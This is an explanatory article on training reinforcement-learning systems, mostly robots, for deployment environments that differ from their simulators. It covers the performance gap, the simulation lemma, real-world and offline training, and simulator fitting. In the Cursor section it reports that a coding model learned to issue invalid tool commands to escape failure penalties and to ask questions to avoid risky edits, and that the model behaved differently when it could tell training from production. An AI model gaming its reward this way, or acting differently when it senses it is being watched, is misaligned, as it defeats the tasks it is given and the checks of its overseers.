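# Training AI systems for deployment environments that are only partly known

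## The problem of training for an environment that is only partly known

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that get more reward. Designers usually train the system in one setting, the training environment, which is very often a simulator, and people then use it in another, the deployment environment. The two never match exactly. Engineers who build a simulator leave things out and guess at quantities they cannot measure, and they cannot foresee everywhere the system will be used. The problem is how to train the system well when its designers know something about the deployment environment but far from everything.

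Roboticists have worked on this problem longest. They call the mismatch between training and deployment environments the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the field's most critical and long-standing challenges. It also occurs in traffic control and in agents built on large language models.

### A robot on a floor of unknown friction

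Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a four-legged robot to walk. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, in this case the robot's control program. At each step it receives 45 numbers, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the velocity a person requests with a joystick. It then outputs an action, which is a set of target angles for the twelve joints. The reward is higher the closer the robot keeps to the requested velocity, and lower when it slips, falls or strains its motors. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, and training adjusts that rule.

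Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine tenths as much when $\gamma = 0.99$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This number, called the effective horizon, is also a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter.

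The standard mathematical framework for this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the classical theorem that in a finite MDP, some policy based only on the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

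That convenience disappears when the friction of the floor is unknown. The robot has no sensor for friction, yet friction affects the result of every step. A process whose full state the agent cannot see is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent must infer the rest from observations that depend on the state. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes the case where a hidden parameter is drawn at random at the start of a task and then stays fixed. For each value of the parameter, the task is an ordinary MDP, but an agent that does not know the value faces a kind of POMDP. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025), which gives terrain friction as an example of such a parameter, extends the idea to hidden quantities that change during the task. Memory is useful in these cases because a foot that slid a moment ago is evidence about the floor, and a policy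 with memory (one whose choice depends on past observations) can act on that evidence.

Naik and colleagues trained one policy with the friction coefficient fixed at 1.0 and another with a value drawn between 0.6 and 1.0 for each episode. The two performed similarly on carpet. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the first policy and in none of ten with the second, though it slipped with both when walking backwards. These are small samples, and if the policies were equally good, three falls in twenty trials would all occur with the first policy about one time in ten. Still, the result illustrates the general problem that a policy that walks well in its training environment can fall on a floor that, as far as the designers can tell, differs mainly in friction.

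### The performance gap and its four sources

The performance gap is the difference between a policy's return in training and its return in deployment:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value of this difference and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is a difference between the two environments and involves no particular return. The reality gap can be large even when the difference in return is small. For example, a simulator can get the colour of the floor badly wrong without harming the performance of Naik's robot, which walks without using its cameras.

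A policy can have a small performance gap and still be bad. A robot that stays lying down, for example, may get the same poor return in every environment. People want a high return in deployment, so one should not take it too literally when Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of the field as choosing the policy with the smallest gap. A second measure that helps is regret, which is how far a policy's return in an environment falls below that of the best policy for that environment, and it is high for the robot that stays lying down.

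Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sort the causes of the gap by the parts of the MDP:

- **Observations.** A simulator can hand the agent the exact and complete state, whereas real sensors miss things and add noise.
- **Actions.** Most simulators carry out a command at once. Real motors lag, and real movements are finer-grained than the commands a simulator allows.
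- **Transitions.** The same action in the same state leads somewhere else, as when a push that moves the robot forward on carpet makes its foot slide on vinyl.
- **Rewards.** Designers write a reward that the simulator can compute, and it may omit something that people care about in deployment.

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the same four headings to agents built on large pretrained models.

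In *Sim2Signal*, Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much each source of mismatch by itself harms the performance of traffic-light controllers. They trained the controllers in one simulator, deployed them in a second one that stood in for the real city, and introduced one mismatch at a time across ten road networks modelled on five real places. They altered observations by adding noise, shortening the range of the vehicle detectors, or making each lane's detector fail with a probability between 5% and 70%. They altered actions by delaying the light's response by 20 to 60 seconds or forbidding certain changes of signal. They altered transitions by changing how drivers follow one another, to imitate rain, snow or heavy vehicles, and they changed the reward to give weight to emissions, safety or fairness.

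Every source of mismatch made the controllers worse. Delayed action did the most damage, while forbidden signal changes, which also belong under "actions", were among the mildest settings, so a mismatch's category is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The reward mismatch had to be measured differently, because the training simulator could not compute the full deployment objective. Only the second simulator included carbon dioxide and near-collisions. Rafi and colleagues therefore had no training figure to subtract from, so they trained a reference policy directly on the true objective and measured each controller's regret against it.

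Using a simulator as the "real" city made it possible to switch on one mismatch at a time, but it also limits the result. The ranking depends on the delay length and noise strength chosen for the simulator, so it may not hold for a real city with short delays and very poor detectors.

### What the designers do not know

Where a mismatch sits is one matter, and why nobody removed it beforehand is another. Designers can be ignorant in four rather different ways.

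The mildest gap in knowledge is an unknown parameter. The simulator has the right form but uses a wrong value, such as a friction coefficient of 1.0 when the floor's is 0.5, or an incorrect payload mass. In principle, a good enough measurement would fix this.

Effects that the simulator leaves out are worse, because no setting of its parameters will reproduce them. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of robot limbs that bend under load when the simulator assumes they are rigid. They also describe batteries whose voltage drops during hard acceleration, so the motors deliver less torque than they did in simulation.

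In practice, it is hard to distinguish an unknown parameter value from an effect the simulator omits. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a two-legged robot on a slippery floor, again with a second simulator in place of reality. The true friction coefficient was 0.25, but fitting the first simulator's friction to recorded motion gave 0.89. A policy trained at the fitted value failed every part of the test, while a policy trained on frictions from 0.4 to 1.2, a range that also excludes the true value, completed 54% of it. Dai and colleagues warn that effects outside a simulator's parameters bias this kind of fit. If that happened here, the error in the fitted friction came partly from some other difference between the two simulators that the first simulator's parameters could not represent.

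The robot and its surroundings also change over time. Joints wear, materials fatigue and temperatures shift, so a simulator that matched the robot in spring may not match it in autumn. Even careful measurements therefore have to be repeated.

The last kind of ignorance concerns other agents who respond. Simulators typically represent people as simple figures with predefined movements, and Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy may learn to exploit these wrong assumptions. The deeper difficulty is that a pedestrian, a competitor or an attacker may behave differently once the policy changes, whereas the friction of a floor stays the same. An engineer can therefore measure the friction in advance, but not how these agents will respond to a policy that does not exist yet.

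If $\theta$ denotes the unknown facts about the environment, an unknown parameter is a fixed $\theta$. If the model leaves out some effects, no available $\theta$ is correct. If the environment changes over time, $\theta$ becomes $\theta_t$. If other agents respond to the policy $\pi$, it becomes $\theta(\pi)$, a function of the policy that the designers are trying to choose. Grand-Clément likewise treats fixed uncertainty, time-varying uncertainty and games against a second player as separate mathematical models.

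### Model-free does not mean simulator-free

A model-based algorithm estimates the environment's transition probabilities and uses the estimate to plan or to train, while a model-free algorithm learns a policy from trials without estimating them. Both kinds can use real or simulated trials, so training in a simulator is not necessarily model-based, even though the simulator is itself a model of the world.

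Most model-free training for robots happens in simulators because it requires more experience than a real robot can quickly gather. Naik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They ran it in 8,192 simulations at once and completed a total of 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At fifty steps a second, a single real robot would need 58 days of nonstop walking to gather as much experience. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to produce walking controllers.

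A single system can also mix the categories. In another part of their work, Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of movement from a real robot and used it to adapt a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, which makes the network a model in the strict sense. They then used the network as a simulator and improved the policy in it with PPO, a model-free algorithm, without using the real robot again.

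Model-free training does not protect against a bad simulator. PPO, for example, doesn't estimate friction, but it still produces a policy suited to the simulator's friction. The policy may also exploit the simulator's flaws, because actions that do so earn reward just as sound actions do.

### How small errors compound

One might hope that a simulator which is nearly right would produce a policy that is nearly as good. Over short horizons that is true, and a classical result known as the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, makes it precise. Take two environments with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action their probabilities for the next state differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance, which is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. Then the values of one and the same policy in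 the two environments differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state an equivalent bound with a 2 in the denominator, because their distance is twice the total variation. The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is squared because a transition error can occur at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each time the policy may lose up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ of future reward. An error in the rewards has a much smaller effect, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, because it does not change which states the agent reaches and enters the bound with only one factor of the horizon.

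Suppose the simulator is 99% right at every step, so $\delta = 0.01$. The bound is then 0.9 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, which is tolerable, but 99 out of a possible 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which is almost no guarantee.

The second figure is too gloomy, though. Lobel and Parr show that the classical argument counts a fresh error of $\delta$ at every step even after the two environments have already drifted apart, until it has misplaced more than the whole of the probability. Their corrected bound is

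$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

This gives bounds of 0.83 out of 10 and 49.7 out of 100. No smaller bounds can hold in general, because there is a case that reaches them. In the robot example, that case would be a robot that walks forever in the simulator, earning 1 per step, but on the real floor has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up. It has a 37% chance of still being upright after a hundred steps on the real floor.

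The corrected figure applies to a single policy run in both the simulator and the real environment. Designers usually want to know how much worse the simulator's best policy performs in the real environment than the best policy for that environment. Lobel and Parr show that this shortfall is at most twice the value error. That limit is 1.65 out of 10 at the short horizon and 99.5 out of 100 at the long one, so it guarantees almost nothing for far-sighted agents.

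These are worst cases, and the errors are smaller in most environments. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a larger constant but averages the error over the situations that the policy reaches in the model, so inaccuracies elsewhere do not affect the bound. Errors still compound in practice. When Dai and colleagues trained their walking policy inside the learned network, they varied how long each imagined run lasted before restarting. With runs of 100 steps, or two seconds, the policy succeeded in 93.6% of simulated trials on the slippery floor. With runs of 1,000 steps it succeeded in only 12.6%, which they attribute to accumulating model error. Runs of 10 steps gave 86.6%, so looking too short a way ahead also reduced success somewhat.

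### The two-action example

A walking robot is too complex for exact comparisons between methods. Grand-Clément's notes contain a much smaller problem, the two-action example, where we can work out everything by hand.

The environment has three states: a start, a good state worth a reward of 1, and a bad state worth 0. From the start, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the bad one. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good and bad states both lead straight back to the start, and the process repeats forever. The designers do not know $p$.

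Suppose the policy takes action 1 with probability $x$. Its chance of reaching the good state on each round is $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. A reward can arrive only at every second step, so the discount weights are $\gamma, \gamma^3, \gamma^5$ and so on, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The return from the start is therefore

$$J = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp + (1-x)(1-p)\bigr]$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction in front is $0.9/0.19 = 4.74$. An agent that knows whether $p$ is 0 or 1 picks the right action every time and earns 4.74. An agent that flips a fair coin forever earns 2.37 whatever $p$ is. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 4.74 if $p = 1$ and nothing if $p = 0$, so an agent trained in a simulator with the wrong $p$ can earn nothing. The right way to act also depends on the kind of ignorance involved. If $p$ is fixed at 0 or 1, the agent can learn it from the first try,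 but if an opponent resets $p$ every round, the first try doesn't reveal its later values.

### Six positions

Researchers and engineers have addressed the problem in six main ways. Some train in the real environment, where trials are slow and sometimes dangerous but the data is free of simulator error. Others train in a simulator and use measurements to make it match the real environment as closely as they can. A popular alternative is to train a single policy across many simulators, with properties such as friction and mass drawn at random from a chosen range. Designers who worry more about disaster than mediocre performance specify the set of environments they consider possible and choose the policy with the highest return in the worst of them. Those who find that too pessimistic look for a policy with low regret in every environment of the set, meaning that its return is never far below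 the best achievable there. Others leave part of the learning until after deployment, when the system can learn from experience which environment it is in.

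## Training in the real environment

An agent that learns by trial and error in the place where it will work needs no description of that place. Developers don't have to estimate the friction of the floor or specify how a customer behaves, so they can't get these details wrong. Training also reflects effects that a simulator would leave out. If the agent trains exactly where people will use it and nothing changes afterwards, there is no gap between its performance in training and in deployment.

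The case for training in the real environment is strongest where nobody knows how to write the simulator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The whip deforms, moves very fast and pushes against the air, and the researchers call its dynamics "intractably complex". The arm started from 30 human demonstrations, practised on a real tower for 75 minutes, and succeeded in all 100 test trials.

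People are hard to simulate too. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. But Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it then behaves differently in training than in production.

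### An update with no transition probabilities in it

Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Someone who knew the transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ could calculate these values from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

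The agent doesn't know $P$, so it does this instead:

1. In state $s$ it takes an action $a$, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one.
2. It observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It computes a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
4. It moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$.

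The state that actually followed replaces the sum over possible next states. Likely states occur more often, so over many trials they get the right weight without anyone calculating it.

In the two-action example with $p = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and every estimate starting at zero, the agent tries action 1 in the first round and reaches the good state. That state's estimate is still zero, so the estimate for action 1 stays at zero. The agent then collects the reward of 1, which raises the good state's estimate to 0.5. In the second round, the target for action 1 is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the action's estimate rises to 0.225. It eventually approaches 4.74, the correct return. If $p$ were 0.8, the bad state would follow action 1 in a fifth of the rounds, and the estimate would settle around 3.79, provided that $\alpha$ shrinks over time. In both cases, the agent learns the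 return without estimating $p$.

### Robots that learn on hardware

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a version of this update to train seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. The reward was 1 if the arm ended an attempt holding something above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. A scripted policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time gathered the first data, and the learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50%. Over four months and about 800 robot-hours, the arms made more than 580,000 attempts. After a further 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, 96% of grasps succeeded on objects that were not in the training set. The policy also learned tricks that nobody programmed, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip. Kalashnikov and colleagues tried out their design choices in a simulator before repeating them on the robots.

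Later systems need far less practice because people help. In HIL-SERL, a system by Luo and colleagues, a person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot arm practise and takes over when it gets stuck. The algorithm draws half of each training batch from the human data and half from the robot's own attempts. Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. After training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each individual task, while policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average.

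When Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the success rate on the three tasks they tested fell to 0%. So an agent that needs no description of the environment may still need a lot of human knowledge about how to do the job.

Larger systems start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence let such a model attempt a task while people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes stepped in to correct it. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The researchers used its predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than a set threshold, then trained the vision-language-action model on all the data with the mark as an extra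 input. In deployment, the robot runs with this input set to "better".

On varied laundry and espresso-making, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts increased speed by 50%. Assembling boxes took 960 attempts per round, and throughput dropped after the first round before it doubled.

Other papers report similar success rates. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy across 16 two-armed robots and averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including brewing tea and restocking groceries. *RL-100* (2025), which also starts from human demonstrations, reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks.

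All of these results come from the developers' own tests, and "the real environment" often means their laboratory. A policy tested on the bench where it trained has almost no performance gap because the training and test environments are the same, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on a different bench. Amin and colleagues provide some evidence of wider use. They ran their robot in a new home, where it folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours without interruption.

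### Training on live users

Training in the real environment is easier for software companies, because their users supply the trials. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes training it on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user accepts with probability $q$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75q - 0.25(1-q) = q - 0.25$, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when $q$ is above 25%.

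Cursor uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; R(s,a)\bigr]$$

The model shows a suggestion $a$ to a user whose code is in state $s$, and the user's response determines $R$. The update makes that suggestion more likely if $R$ was positive and less likely if it was negative, and it needs no model of how programmers decide. This formula treats each suggestion as a separate decision, but longer tasks don't require a model of the environment either. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$.

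The formula holds only for actions drawn from the current policy, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Users benefited mainly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

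Composer handles longer tasks, and Cursor can release a new version, trained on user responses, about every five hours. When Jackson and colleagues compared versions on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Designers still have to write the reward when a model trains in the real environment, and Cursor had trouble with this when training Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

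Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users want their work done, and that each one amounts to a bug report. That seems too optimistic to me as a general rule, because Cursor noticed the clarifying questions only because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits.

### Learning from a log of real trials

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past trials, without running new ones. This is attractive when trials are slow or dangerous, but it causes a problem in step 3 of Q-learning, where the target uses the highest estimate among all the actions available in the next state. The log covers only the actions that someone took, so the network has to extrapolate for the others. Some of these estimates are too high, and taking the maximum favors them.

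Suppose eight untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the network's errors in estimating their values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the eight estimates will then average about 0.78. This inflated estimate enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get less than it expected and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from a log can't try the action to correct the error.

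Kalashnikov and colleagues' grasping robots succeeded in 87% of attempts when their policy was trained on logged data alone. Adding 28,000 fresh attempts, less than 5% more data, cut failures from 13% to 4%. The researchers think the fresh data probably corrected "over-optimistic extrapolations".

Pessimistic methods correct the problem without new trials by marking down whatever the log says little about. In its simplest form, pessimism ranks actions by

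$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - k\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ measures how uncertain the estimate is and $k$ sets the degree of caution. With $k = 2$, a well-tested action with an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.5. An untried action with an estimate of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores only 0.38, so the policy stays with what it knows. Conservative Q-learning, which *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists among the lower-risk ways to learn from a fixed dataset, gets a similar effect by pushing down the estimates of actions that are rare or absent in the log.

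Other methods also stay close to the logged data. Amin and colleagues build on an objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from the one that collected the log. Wang and colleagues use a high quantile of the estimated values of logged actions instead of the maximum, so the target never depends on an untried action.

Caution can reduce the reward an agent earns. In the two-action example with $p = 1$, if the log comes from an operator who always took action 2, every round in it ended in the bad state. The log gives a pessimistic model-free agent no evidence that action 1 is any better, so the agent may keep earning nothing when it could earn 4.74. Wang and colleagues warn that estimates learned offline can become too conservative for later practice on the robot. They therefore train with the same objective before and during deployment, and use new trials to supply what is missing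 from the log.

### What real trials cost and what they miss

Real trials are often criticized as too slow. Naik and colleagues' robot would have needed 58 days, but much of that time is due to its algorithm, which was designed for plentiful simulated data. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot, built from about $2,200 of parts, that learned to walk from scratch on hardware in about an hour with either of two algorithms. Its task was easier because it only had to move back and forth inside a small arena.

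Human time may now be the tighter limit. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot got better at plugging in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of data, and half of its attempts were then faster than the fastest human-operated demonstration. Collecting that data took two hours, mostly because of resets and other overhead. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used 96 robots, operators still labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes.

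Exploration can also damage the robot and its surroundings. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own robot programs and learns from the results. The agent swung a robot's base into a cabinet, overloaded a wrist while lifting a bucket and drove an elbow into a camera. Engineers can install a shield that blocks dangerous actions, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that shields often need special hardware set-ups.

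Training can also penalise collisions and excessive force. An agent has to collide a few times before it learns from such a penalty, which is a good reason to teach that part in simulation, as *SLAC* (2025) does. *SafeExplorer* (2026) adds a controller that takes over when a robot is about to fall. It reduced falls during training, but only in simulation, and it does not replace emergency stops or human supervision. The safest versions of real-world training therefore tend to use a simulator as well.

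Rare events are a harder problem, because an agent can't learn from events it never encounters. An event that occurs on average once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000 trials. Tests can miss rare failures for the same reason. Even the perfect record in *RL-100* is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a robot that does a job 500 times a day would fail more than once a day on average.

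Wang and colleagues answer that a fleet meets rare cases that a single robot would miss. Sixteen robots, each making an attempt every four minutes, day and night, would meet the one-in-10,000 event about every two days. At Tab's volume, a one-in-a-million event happens 400 times a day. Meeting rare events this often helps if they are nuisances, but not if they are disasters that must not happen even once. People can stage some unusual events, as Luo and colleagues did when they forced a gripper open mid-task and the robot grasped the part again. They can also stage dangerous events in a simulator, if they think of them.

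Finally, the environment may change after training ends. An agent that learned action 1 while $p = 1$ gets no reward if $p$ later becomes 0, even if its training environment was perfect. Wang and colleagues make the same point about robots, which keep meeting new homes, objects and users. Their solution, like Cursor's, is to keep training during deployment. This works when the environment changes more slowly than the developers can retrain. Retraining in five hours is fast enough for a gradual shift in how people write code, but a robot that steps onto a wet floor has to adjust within a few steps.

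## Making the simulator match the real environment

Simulated trials are far cheaper and safer than real ones. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot on 1.966 billion simulated steps, but used less than five minutes of recordings from the real robot to correct the simulator.

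If a few minutes of measurement can remove most of a simulator's errors, it makes sense to use scarce real trials to improve the simulator, then do the long training in simulation. Engineers can also repeat a simulated experiment exactly, which Aljalbout and colleagues consider impossible with a real robot.

### Where robot simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues pair each source of error with the failure it tends to cause. These are the main ones:

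| Source of error | Common simplification | What can go wrong on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at single points and don't deform | A gripped object slips or the grasp becomes unstable |
| Friction and mass | One fixed value, often a guess | The robot overshoots or undershoots |
| Delay | Motors respond at once | Fast movements become jerky or unstable |
| Batteries | The voltage never drops | Motors deliver less torque than in training |
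| Sensors | Noise is random and of constant size | The policy fails when errors persist or depend on the situation |
| Numerical integration | Time advances in finite steps | Small errors add up over a long task |

Some of these errors are small but still matter. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, found a delay of 7.5 milliseconds in ANYmal, a four-legged robot. At top speed, one of its joints turns nearly four degrees in that time. In another robot, a hip joint's inertia was about four times what they expected from the motor alone, partly because the design files seem to have understated the leg's inertia. Testing the parts separately would have missed this, so they fitted the simulator to the movements of the whole robot.

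### Fitting the simulator's parameters

System identification keeps the simulator's equations and searches for the parameter values that best reproduce recorded motion. Bjelonic and colleagues did it in five steps:

1. They hung the robot in the air, swung all its joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency, and recorded about 20 seconds of joint positions.
2. They chose what to fit: inertia, damping, friction and a position offset for each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. For twelve joints, that makes 49 numbers.
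3. They replayed the same commands in 4,096 simulations, each with a different guess at these numbers, and measured how far the simulated joints strayed from the recorded ones.
4. A search algorithm drew new guesses near the best ones and tested them in the same way. This took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.
5. They trained a walking policy in the fitted simulator and ran it on the robot without further training.

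The error in step 3 for a set of parameters $\mathbf{p}$ is the average squared distance between real and simulated joint positions over the $k$ recorded moments:

$$\ell(\mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert \mathbf{q}_i^{\text{real}} - \mathbf{q}_i^{\text{sim}}(\mathbf{p})\right\rVert^2$$

With a policy trained in the unfitted simulator, ANYmal lost control after walking forward for about three seconds, and a crane had to catch it. With a policy trained in the fitted simulator, it walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second when the commanded speed was 1. It also used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in earlier tests. Not all of that saving is due to the simulator, because the earlier tests used an older version of the robot and Bjelonic and colleagues had also written a new reward for saving energy.

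Bjelonic and colleagues did not need to vary the properties of the robot's joints during training, but they still varied the ground friction because it cannot be measured while the robot hangs in the air.

A simulator can closely match recorded motion even if its parameters are wrong. If a joint's inertia, damping and control gains all double, it moves just as before, so recordings of its position are the same in both cases. Bjelonic and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the gains as known. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes how to design test movements that separate the effects of different parameters. These movements made the fitted values more accurate for three simulated robots and improved the match to a real humanoid's motion.

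When a simulator's equations are right, fitting it to a log can show what untried actions would do. In the two-action example with $p = 1$, the log contained only action 2, which always led to the bad state, so the pessimistic model-free agent had no reason to try action 1. A simulator of this example has a single parameter, and fitting it to the log gives $p = 1$, so it correctly predicts that action 1 leads to the good state. An agent trained in it earns 4.74. If the equations were wrong and both actions led to the bad state, the log would be the same. The simulator would still predict 4.74 for action 1, but the agent would earn nothing.

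### Learning a correction

If no parameter values can reproduce the real motion, engineers can keep the simulator and learn a correction for it. This is called grounding. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, built on a method that changes the agent's action before the simulator carries it out:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and in the simulator, and record both.
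2. Use the real data to train a forward model, $f_{\text{real}}(s,a)$, which predicts the next state.
3. Use the simulated data to train an inverse model, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s,s')$, which finds the action that takes the simulator from state $s$ to state $s'$.
4. Whenever the agent chooses action $a$, have the simulator carry out $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s, f_{\text{real}}(s,a))$ instead.
5. Improve the policy in this corrected simulator, then start again.

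Suppose that $p = 1$ in the simulator of the two-action example but $p = 0$ in reality. When the agent chooses action 1, the forward model predicts the bad state. In the simulator, action 2 leads there, so the simulator carries out action 2 instead. The correction swaps the two actions, and the agent learns that action 2 is the right choice in reality.

This method had produced a walk for the small humanoid robot NAO that was over 43% faster than the best hand-coded one. But its forward model predicts only the most likely next state, which is a problem when outcomes vary. Desai and colleagues put foam under the turf of a robot football pitch to make the ground uneven, and after two rounds of grounding the robot fell in all ten trials. They then trained a forward model that predicts a range of next states with their probabilities. With this model, the robot walked almost as fast and fell in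 one of ten trials.

Reinforcement learning can also train the correction directly. *ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) recorded a humanoid robot's movements and replayed its actions in the simulator. A second policy learned to adjust each action so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. If the simulator's motors are too strong, for example, this policy learns to weaken the leg commands, so a jump that fails on the real robot also fails in simulation. The researchers then retrained the main policy in the corrected simulator. They removed the correction before running the policy on the robot, because the real motors in this example are already weaker.

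Gao and colleagues needed a motion-capture system to compare the two robots moment by moment. Dao and Fern did without one by ignoring the order of events. They pooled the recorded joint positions, joint speeds and actions, and compared the distribution of each with its simulated counterpart. To do this for one quantity, they sorted the $n$ real and $n$ simulated values and averaged the differences between them:

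$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest real and simulated values. Dao and Fern trained a small neural network to reduce these differences by adding torque to the simulated joints.

To test the method on hardware, the researchers tied a spring to one of the robot's rear legs and told it to walk forward at 1 metre per second for four seconds. With the original policy, the robot stopped 2 metres short and turned 40 degrees off course. After retraining in the corrected simulator, it stopped 18 centimetres short and kept its heading. It could also walk sideways in a direction where it had previously failed.

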